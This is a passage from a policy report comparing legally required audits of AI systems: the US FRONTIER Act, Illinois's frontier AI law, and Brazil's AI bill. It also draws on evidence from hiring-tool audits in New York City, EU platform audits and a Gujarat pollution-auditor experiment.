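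The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced, with no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the FRONTIER Act hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats are set to control both chambers of that Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).

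Two other bills from this Congress would require outside checks on AI systems. The AI Civil Rights Act, from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, would require independent auditors to examine algorithms that could plausibly cause discrimination or other harm in areas such as hiring, housing and credit. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced systems to an Energy Department testing programme before release, which is closer to government testing than to an audit.

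### Who gets to read the report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what voluntary evaluators publish, and Illinois's bill would largely leave that control with developers. Under the Senate-passed text, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. No official reviews the redactions in advance, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get only the redacted copy.

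The public may see even less. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the signed law and mentions only a published "high-level summary" and a copy of the report for state officials who request it. If the law requires nothing more, most readers will depend on the company's own description of its audit.

Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the IVO would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the final text before officials saw it. The under secretary and the US attorney general could ask for the unredacted version and supporting material. If they or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction in the public version was too broad, the under secretary would have 30 days to review it.

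This arrangement is better because someone without a stake in the company's reputation can compare the two versions. But the bill also lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", though only as far as "reasonably necessary". A report on whether safeguards are adequate is mostly about such mechanisms, so a developer could try to remove the most informative pages. How much it could remove would depend largely on how strictly the under secretary applied that limit.

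### Companies and critics

OpenAI has changed its position on audit bills more than Anthropic has. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier safety, while Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both companies later supported the Illinois law. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the audit proposal in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate.

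OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill. Its endorsement may partly reflect a wish to avoid stricter state laws, since a single federal audit would suit a large developer better than separate audits in several states. The endorsement still weakens the argument that mandatory audits would be unworkable, because OpenAI would be one of the first companies to undergo them.

Cost is a weak objection to these measures. In Illinois, a $1 million audit would cost a covered company at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold could cover a firm with sales of about $17 million a year, but that firm would have spent an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, supporters make the same point by contrasting large developers with "smaller innovators" who would stay exempt.

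NetChoice's complaint that nobody can meaningfully measure catastrophic risk is more serious. It matters much more for the FRONTIER Act's IVOs, which would have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, than for a compliance audit, where the auditor checks whether a company did what it said it would do. The IVOs would also be at greater risk of capture, because a vague standard gives an auditor more room to favour the client that pays it.

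Some civil society groups think the catastrophic-risk laws cover too few risks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, criticised Colorado for replacing its broader 2024 AI law with one based on notices, saying the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". CDT says there is little agreement on which AI risks are key or how they might arise, which is a reason not to limit every audit law to the same short list of disasters.

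Extending frontier audits to cover discrimination would probably be a mistake, because whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on how an employer uses it. A separate audit requirement for high-risk systems, like the one in the AI Civil Rights Act, could involve different auditors and clearer tests.

### The attempt to override state laws

President Trump's Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments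 on a policy statement arguing that federal rules could displace state laws such as Colorado's.

None of these steps cancels a state audit duty. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws remain in force unless someone successfully challenges them. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the task force can block a state law only if the Commerce Department refers it, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The administration would also have a hard time arguing that SB 315 conflicts with federal audit rules for frontier developers, because there are none, but it could still argue that Illinois is improperly regulating interstate commerce.

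Colorado's experience suggests that a lawsuit can push a state to weaken its AI law even without a ruling. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's AI law, as reported in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. Colorado legislators had their own doubts about the old law, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive. Illinois could face similar pressure in the year before its audits begin.

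Congress could settle the matter with a statute. The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing new duties on AI developers covering third-party audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. New York City's audits of hiring tools would probably survive because they don't concern catastrophic risk.

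The override would take effect immediately, but federal compliance audits wouldn't start for another year. If the bill became law in October 2027, Illinois would lose its January 2028 audits and developers wouldn't have to be audited until October 2028. SB 315 already offers a smoother transition by letting developers comply through a state-designated federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires audits about as strict as its own, or stricter. The voluntary White House accord wouldn't qualify.

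The bill's sponsors are rewriting it for the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that a summary Trahan published on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would remain in force. For example, Illinois would require an audit of a developer that has $600 million in yearly revenue and has spent $800 million on AI over three years, but that spending is too low for the FRONTIER Act's audits. The developer would need no audit under the bill as introduced, but the Illinois requirement should still apply under floor preemption.

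A floor would be harder to apply to the largest companies. The Illinois audit covers compliance with more of a developer's duties, but the federal IVO would assess whether the safeguards are adequate, which is more important. Somebody would have to decide whether the Illinois audit is "more protective" before the companies hired their auditors.

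## How would Brazil's AI bill have systems checked?

Brazil's AI bill would rely on a public authority to check AI systems, whereas Illinois and the FRONTIER Act rely on auditors that developers hire. The Senate passed the bill, 2338/2023, in December 2024. It was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in August 2026, and the Chamber had apparently not voted on it by early December. Under the Senate's version, companies would assess their own high-risk systems and share the results with a regulator, which could challenge them. Outside auditors would have at most a small role.

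### Where the bill stands

The Senate voted on the bill on 10 December 2024, and its official record names four senators who opposed it (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. A special committee there held 12 public hearings between May and September, which the digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil (2025) summarised in a report.

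In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed the vote on the bill and made it conditional on an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the bill, was still drafting a report on it (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). In July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) calls the result "legal limbo".

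On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) listed the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. On 3 December, Ribeiro attended a panel on AI law at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026).

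The bill should survive the change of legislature in early 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that came from the Senate from being shelved. But if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate. The president can also veto all or part of it. The article numbers below refer to the Senate's version, and the Chamber may well change some of these provisions.

### One coordinator and many regulators

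Article 4 of the bill before Brazil's National Congress defines the competent authority as a federal body with technical and decision-making autonomy. The authority would coordinate a National System for Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA), which also includes federal sector regulators. For example, the health regulator would deal with diagnostic software, and the central bank with AI in banking.

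Article 16 divides the work between the competent authority and the sector regulators. The competent authority issues general guidance on how AI affects fundamental rights and publishes a combined list of high-risk systems. The sector regulators decide which systems in their own fields go on that list, and they receive and analyse the companies' impact assessments, so people who understand hospitals review hospital software. The sector regulators are not subordinate to the competent authority, so it can't simply order a lax regulator to do better.

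Vilela, in a column for the newspaper Brasília Capital, identifies the coordinator as the ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency. The ANPD would also regulate activities that have no sector regulator. Two senators, Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus, proposed amendments to delete the provisions in Articles 46 and 47 that give it this second role. According to a Federal Senate committee report, they objected that the provisions would concentrate too much power in the agency. The committee accepted both amendments in part.

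The ANPD already has some power to audit, independent of the AI bill. Under Brazil's 2018 data protection law, people can ask a company to explain the criteria behind an automated decision about them. If the company refuses, citing trade secrecy, the agency may audit the system for discrimination (Article 20). It can also carry out or order audits as part of its general supervision of how companies handle personal data. An audit by the agency itself would be a government inspection in the sense used here.

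The agency has shown it will act against a large developer. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, with a daily fine if it didn't comply. It lifted the ban the next month after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. The case was about consent and privacy rather than whether a model was dangerous, so it is better evidence of the agency's willingness to act than of its ability to evaluate models.

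In December 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill, which Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business newspaper, describes as a companion bill that creates the SIA. The reason is probably constitutional. Only Brazil's president may propose laws that create federal executive bodies, and Bill 2338 came from a senator, Rodrigo Pacheco, so a court might have struck down the parts that set up the SIA. If Congress passed only Bill 2338, Brazil could end up with duties but no properly established authority to enforce them.

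### Audit, inspection or self-assessment?

Article 3 lists "auditability" among the principles for AI, throughout a system's life and in proportion to its risk. This means that somebody should be able to audit the system, but it doesn't require an audit. A company could meet the principle by keeping good records, even if no outsider ever reads them.

The main provisions on checking are as follows.

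| Provision | Kind of check | Who does it | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment of risk (Article 12) | Self-assessment | The developer or deployer | Option, but a sector regulator can ask for one |
| Reclassification of a system (Article 12) | Official decision about its risk category | The competent authority, with sector regulators | Option for the authority |
| Impact assessment on request (Article 12) | Self-assessment | The company, on the authority's order | Option for the authority, then a duty for the company |
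| Accredited bodies (Article 16) | Outside help with identifying and classifying risk | Private or public bodies that regulators accredit | Option for regulators |
| Tests, logs and records (Article 18) | Self-assessment | The developer and deployer | Duty for high-risk systems, which sector regulators can relax or waive |
| Algorithmic impact assessment (Article 25) | Self-assessment that a regulator receives | The developer or deployer | Duty for high-risk systems |
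| Preliminary assessment and documented tests of general-purpose models (Articles 29 and 30) | Self-assessment | The developer | Duty; the one on documented tests is for models with systemic risk |

(A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, such as a shop that screens job applicants with software it bought.)

In the preliminary assessment, a company uses a simplified process to work out how risky its system is. Article 12 encourages companies to do this by treating it as good practice, which can count in their favour if they later face a penalty. They can also use the result as evidence that they meet the bill's requirements on security, transparency and ethics. The second incentive seems too generous, because a company that has underestimated its system's risk could present the mistaken result as evidence of compliance.

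The authority's main safeguard against this is its power to reclassify a system as high-risk after notifying the company, hearing its defence and working with the sector regulators. It can also order an impact assessment if it gives reasons. The order requires another document from the company, not an inspection of the system, though the regulators may have other powers to inspect it.

Of these provisions, Article 16 comes closest to creating a private audit profession. Regulators "may accredit" conformity assessment bodies that offer companies services for identifying and classifying risk. These bodies would tell a company which category its system belongs to, a much narrower job than checking whether the safeguards work. They would also be selling advice to the companies they assess, which notified bodies in the EU may not do.

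Article 34 covers conformity assessment. Companies that have done the optional preliminary assessment can get priority in the procedure. The term "conformity assessment" doesn't by itself mean that a company must undergo a third-party audit.

Article 15 could do more for auditing than the principle in Article 3. It lets regulators, when adding new uses to the high-risk list, consider whether a system is so opaque or hard to audit that this significantly hinders its supervision. A company that designs a system nobody can examine might therefore face more duties. This is a sensible incentive, but it depends on regulators noticing the problem from outside.

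### What the Senate weakened

Pacheco introduced the original bill in May 2023, based on a draft by a commission of legal experts. It required a preliminary assessment of every AI system before sale or use (Article 13). The Senate's version made the assessment optional for companies by using the word "poderá" ("may") in a passage of Article 12 that Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, quotes and wants to reword. Mecias de Jesus had proposed deleting the provisions on preliminary assessment altogether, according to an earlier committee report from Senado Federal, but the committee rejected his amendment.

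The original version required a company that classified its system as low-risk to document why, so an investigator could later check the reasoning. Under the Senate's version, a company may have no such document until a regulator asks for one, and it would then write the assessment knowing that it was under suspicion.

Article 23 of the original bill also required impact assessments to be carried out by people with the necessary technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and with "functional independence". The competent authority had to specify when professionals from outside the supplier must carry out or audit the assessment. This would have given the authority a clear legal basis for requiring outside audits of, say, police software, but it didn't require third-party audits in every case, and the authority could have chosen very few.

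Under Article 25 of the Senate's version, the developer or deployer is responsible for the assessment instead, while the competent authority sets general criteria for it and decides how often companies must update it. The authority might be able to use those criteria to bring in outsiders, but a company that objected would have a better case than under the original bill, since Article 25 doesn't mention outsiders.

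The Senate version also drops credit scoring from the high-risk list, now in Article 14, although some lending might still count as an essential private service. Article 14 exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, or that are only an "intermediate technology" and don't influence the decision. The exemption is reasonable for a program that sorts files by date, but the company will usually be the first to judge whether its own system qualifies.

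The Senate's version is stronger in two respects. The original bill required an impact assessment only when the company's own preliminary assessment had found a high risk, so a company that underestimated the risk could avoid it. Article 25 of the Senate's version requires one whenever the system or its use is high-risk, whatever the company concluded. The Senate also wrote fuller rules for general-purpose and generative AI, which the 2023 text had barely covered.

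People disagree about who was responsible for the weakening. An opinion piece in Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, blamed lobbying by technology companies and industry for changes to the text in November 2024, and accused the government of helping to dismantle the proposal. The newspaper also reported that the government and opposition reached a deal a week later, and that Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the bill, removed some passages so that it could pass in committee. That dispute was mainly about disinformation and the integrity of information, so it doesn't explain why the assessment became optional.

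### A hiring tool

Suppose a company in São Paulo sells a supermarket chain software that ranks job applicants. The software marks down applicants with long commutes, so people from certain poor neighbourhoods get low scores. Under the bill, this is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at an unjustified disadvantage.

Article 14 lists recruitment and candidate screening as high-risk. The developer could argue that its tool is only an intermediate technology because a manager makes the final choice. This would be a weak argument if managers only look at the top 50 names.

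The developer can skip the preliminary assessment but must do an algorithmic impact assessment and share it with the sector regulator. The impact assessment should describe the tool's effects on fundamental rights and the measures to prevent, reduce or reverse harm. The developer must also test the tool, keep records and take measures against discriminatory bias. The supermarket must document how it uses the tool and how much people supervise it.

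It is unclear which regulator would receive the assessment. Brazil's labour ministry has its own inspectors, but it may not count as a sector authority, because Article 4 defines those as bodies that regulate specific sectors of activity, and hiring happens in every sector. If no sector regulator is responsible, the assessment would presumably go to the ANPD.

The assessment might reveal the problem if the developer compared scores by neighbourhood, but a developer that compared only men and women would miss the fault and still send the regulator an accurate report. An experienced official might ask why the model used journey time. To find out how much it affected the scores, someone would have to run the tool on test applications or examine its data, and Article 25 doesn't require an independent person to do either.

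A rejected applicant has other ways to start a check. Article 6 gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation, a right to challenge the decision and a right to human review, within limits. Under Article 11 they can go to the regulator or to court, alone or as a group. Brazilian judges can appoint a technical expert to examine disputed evidence, so the first independent person to inspect the tool might well be an expert in a lawsuit, possibly years after the supermarket started using it.

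The bill's rules would be stricter for a government agency that used an AI tool to hire staff than for a supermarket that used the same tool. Article 23 requires public bodies to record who used a high-risk system and for what purpose, and to publish preliminary assessments, preferably on their websites. They must also stop using a system if its impact assessment identifies risks that they can't eliminate or substantially reduce, and the bill has no equally plain rule for the supermarket.

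### A general-purpose model

Article 29 requires the developer of a general-purpose or generative system to do a preliminary assessment of its expected risks, including systemic risk. This would apply to the chatbot developer whose model refused all 2,000 requests for help with biological weapons, whereas the assessment is optional for the maker of the hiring tool.

The bill defines systemic risk as potential harm from a general-purpose and generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Unlike the EU's AI Act and Biden's order, the bill sets no computing threshold in its definition. This avoids tying the law to a number that will soon be out of date, but it also leaves the developer to decide, at first, whether its own model qualifies. A model that helps amateurs make biological weapons clearly threatens the right to life, so it ought to qualify,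 but a developer that trusted the model's 2,000 refusals could conclude that it doesn't.

If the model does have systemic risk, Article 30 requires the developer to document its tests and the remaining risks before offering the model commercially. The developer must also publish a summary of the training data. The documentation requirement has the same weakness as Biden's reporting duty, because a safety team that tested the model only with easy requests could document those tests truthfully and still give a false impression of the model.

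Internal use is another gap. Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real conditions, which have to comply. A developer could train a model with dangerous abilities and keep it in the laboratory without doing any of the assessments. If its staff used the model in their everyday work, the company might have put it "into service", but it would have an incentive to call this research.

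Brazil would enforce the rules against a foreign developer mostly through the developer's business in Brazil. The maximum fine is R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation, which would hurt a company selling hiring software but might have little effect on a frontier developer. The EU's maximum fine rises with worldwide turnover, so it deters companies of that size much more strongly. A ban on offering its product in Brazil would matter more to a frontier developer than the Brazilian fine.

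### Does Brazil require what the US orders left out?

Brazil's bill imposes no requirements yet, while Biden's Order 14110 bound developers for almost fifteen months. If the bill passes, its duties will be harder to remove than Biden's were, because a new president can't revoke a statute alone. Trump's Order 14409 and the accord with six companies are voluntary, so the Brazilian bill would have much more legal force than current US federal policy.

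Brazil's bill and Biden's order differ less in who does the checking. Under both, companies would write the documents and officials would read them, but no body independent of the developer would have to confirm that they were right. Brazil's regulators could do more about a document they doubted. They could reclassify the system and order another assessment, and the ANPD already has audit powers where personal data are involved.

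Brazil and the US would also check different things. The Brazilian bill mostly covers AI's effects on people's rights in particular uses, such as hiring, school admissions, public benefits and policing. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, calls it a rights-based model of regulation. The US orders concentrate on national security. Biden's reporting duty covered weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, and Trump's voluntary framework covers only cyber capabilities. A biased hiring tool would get a compulsory assessment in Brazil but no check under the US provisions for frontier developers. US agencies could spend weeks testing a model that excelled at hacking, whereas in Brazil its developer would mainly have to document its own tests.

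Brazil's bill would make more information public than either US order, neither of which required publication of test results. The original 2023 bill would have made the conclusions of impact assessments public, except for trade secrets, and the Senate kept that principle. Public bodies would also have to publish their preliminary assessments. The conclusions of a self-assessment are of limited use without the evidence behind them, but a journalist could compare them with what happened later.

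Brazil's AI bill would require impact assessments of high-risk systems and would let a public authority question those assessments. It is therefore mostly wrong to say that Brazil mandates the third-party audits that the US executive orders left out. The Illinois law comes closer to requiring such audits.

In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved another bill, on the rights of AI consumers, that includes audits to combat algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Committee approval is an early step, and the value of these audits would depend on who carried them out.

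### Too much power or too little capacity?

Business critics think the main bill asks too much. A May 2026 article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios argued that a law meant to give companies predictability could do the opposite if the Chamber left the text unchanged. The criticism has some basis. The Senate's version leaves many details to later regulations, including the criteria for impact assessments, how often companies must update them, and which companies can skip some duties, so developers can't yet tell how much work an assessment would take. However, a more detailed statute would have locked in methods that are still changing quickly, and companies that oppose the duties themselves would have disliked it just as much.

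The objection about concentrated power seems weaker. The sector regulators keep their independence, and the authority can reclassify a company's system only after the company has had a chance to defend itself. Hiring tools might escape supervision altogether if no authority covered the fields that lack their own regulator.

Digital-rights groups have the opposite worry. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants changes to how the bill classifies risk. Its earlier paper on the original bill, *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023), argued that preventing AI from reproducing structural discrimination requires active responsibility from the design stage onwards. An optional preliminary assessment fits badly with that aim. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) also made proposals to the Chamber on impact assessments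 and the national system.

Both sides should be concerned about whether regulators would have enough staff. If companies submitted assessments of 3,000 high-risk systems in the first year, and an official needed three working days to read each one carefully, the reading would take 9,000 days. That is about 41 people working full time, more than the 36 in the EU unit that evaluates models. Spreading the work over many regulators would help, but each would then need its own specialists. The ANPD would have to coordinate the system and cover the fields without a regulator while still enforcing the data protection law.

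If regulators can't keep up, companies will learn that nobody reads the assessments, and their quality will fall. Regulators would do better to read a random sample carefully and have independent experts repeat the tests behind some of them. The Chamber could make this easier by restoring the 2023 clause on outside professionals, at least for systems whose mistakes are hard to reverse. That would add some cost for the companies affected, and Brazil would face the same shortage of qualified auditors as everyone else.

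## Do legally required audits work where they have been tried?

Illinois's audits of frontier developers don't start until 2028, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether mandatory frontier audits work. The closest evidence comes from audits of hiring software in New York City, large online platforms in the European Union, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Only the Gujarat case includes a randomised experiment, though it is the furthest from AI.

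### Hiring tools in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the tool advances 240 men and 120 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and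 for combinations such as Black women.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and usually warrants a closer look. The tool in this example, at 0.75, falls below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so the employer could publish the result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

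In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have been waiting for an auditor or have put the report where nobody would find it. Many had probably decided that the law didn't apply to them, as 23 of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey said. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an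 audit, depending on how each describes its decisions. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

Some employers complied by giving up the tools. One told the researchers that it no longer used them for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others doing the same. This helps applicants only if human recruiters are fairer than the tools. The researchers' sample consisted mostly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

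The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, miss that threshold. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers with biased tools may also face less financial risk if they break the audit law than if they obey it. A continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year, whereas a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, because the unpublished audits aren't available for comparison.

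Posted audits remained rare. By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Better evidence of actual violations came in December 2025 from the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies. His office reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, and the comptroller's staff found 17 that it had missed (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The sample is too small to estimate a citywide violation rate, and some of the 17 may not be actual violations.

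According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The department relied on complaints, and applicants who don't know an employer uses AI are unlikely to complain about it. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

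### Large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives companies much less room to decide that they are exempt. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must hire an independent auditor to check at least once a year whether it meets its duties under the Act. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The companies must also publish the reports. Nearly all do, although Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* lists two platforms, Temu and XNXX, as missing from the 2025 round.

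The auditors are mostly large accounting and consulting firms, such as EY, Deloitte and KPMG, and the platforms choose and pay them. The 2026 reports were out by 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) called such documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The most detailed count of results is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers the 2025 round. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in the system looking useful, but its figures are not especially flattering.

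Across 23 services, 79% of auditors' opinions on individual duties were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative. These shares add up to 100%, so they apparently exclude duties that auditors declined to judge. But auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, largely because failing one duty is generally enough to get one. Only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive overall opinion.

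The averages conceal large differences between duties:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | Auditor could not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect children's privacy and safety | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
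| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were willing to fail their clients on specific duties, such as telling people about a decision. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, including threats to elections and public health, most resemble what frontier AI laws require of developers. Auditors' most common opinion on these duties was "positive with comments", which KPMG attributes to the duties' broad and subjective wording.

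For about one service in six, the auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk, mainly because the Commission was already investigating. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion for the same reason. Abstaining is prudent for an auditor, whose opinion the Commission might soon contradict, but it leaves the public without an independent view on the most disputed questions. The problem was different at the online retailer Zalando, whose auditors said they didn't have enough evidence.

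Negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second. Some of that drop is probably real improvement, since platforms had a year to fix the faults auditors had pointed out. However, four services were new to the second round, and at least one company had changed its auditor.

That company was X. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was relatively critical, including on duties that the Commission was investigating. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a University of Amsterdam research project, reports that X then replaced FTI with BDO. By KPMG's count, BDO gave X no negative opinions on individual duties, though its overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations. X may have had other reasons for the change, and BDO's work may have been sound. But the system does not stop a platform from changing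 auditors because it disliked the last report.

Researchers also object to the use of compliance benchmarks that platforms defined themselves (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). For example, if a platform defines "without undue delay" as within ten days and the auditor accepts that definition, the platform will pass if it takes nine days, even if two would be reasonable. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the 19 reports from the first round and found serious problems with how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data, such as their figures on removed content. Some second-round reports still didn't specify how the auditor had tested compliance with each duty.

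It is hard to tell how much the European Commission uses the audits. The recitals of the EU's audit rules, reproduced by Lexaris, describe audits as "one among several sources of information and analysis" for regulators. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Digital Services Act and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine for X. KPMG links the investigations to the answers to those requests and doesn't mention audit findings as a trigger.

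These audits will soon cover ChatGPT, the main product of the frontier developer OpenAI. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine in August 2026. *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) puts its EU users at 159 million. The first audit report will probably not appear before late 2027. It should cover topics such as illegal content and the protection of children, but it won't cover the security of OpenAI's model weights or the capabilities of its unreleased models.

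### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

New York and the EU have no comparison group, so nobody knows what employers and platforms would have done without the audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that did have a comparison group. The researchers worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator and studied 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories.

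Gujarat had required yearly audits of such plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and smoke. The safeguards were good on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms for false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

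The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
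- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of those plants. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

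Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms often worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly at plants under the new rules. This is useful for designing an audit law because it shows that the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors putting 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

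Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

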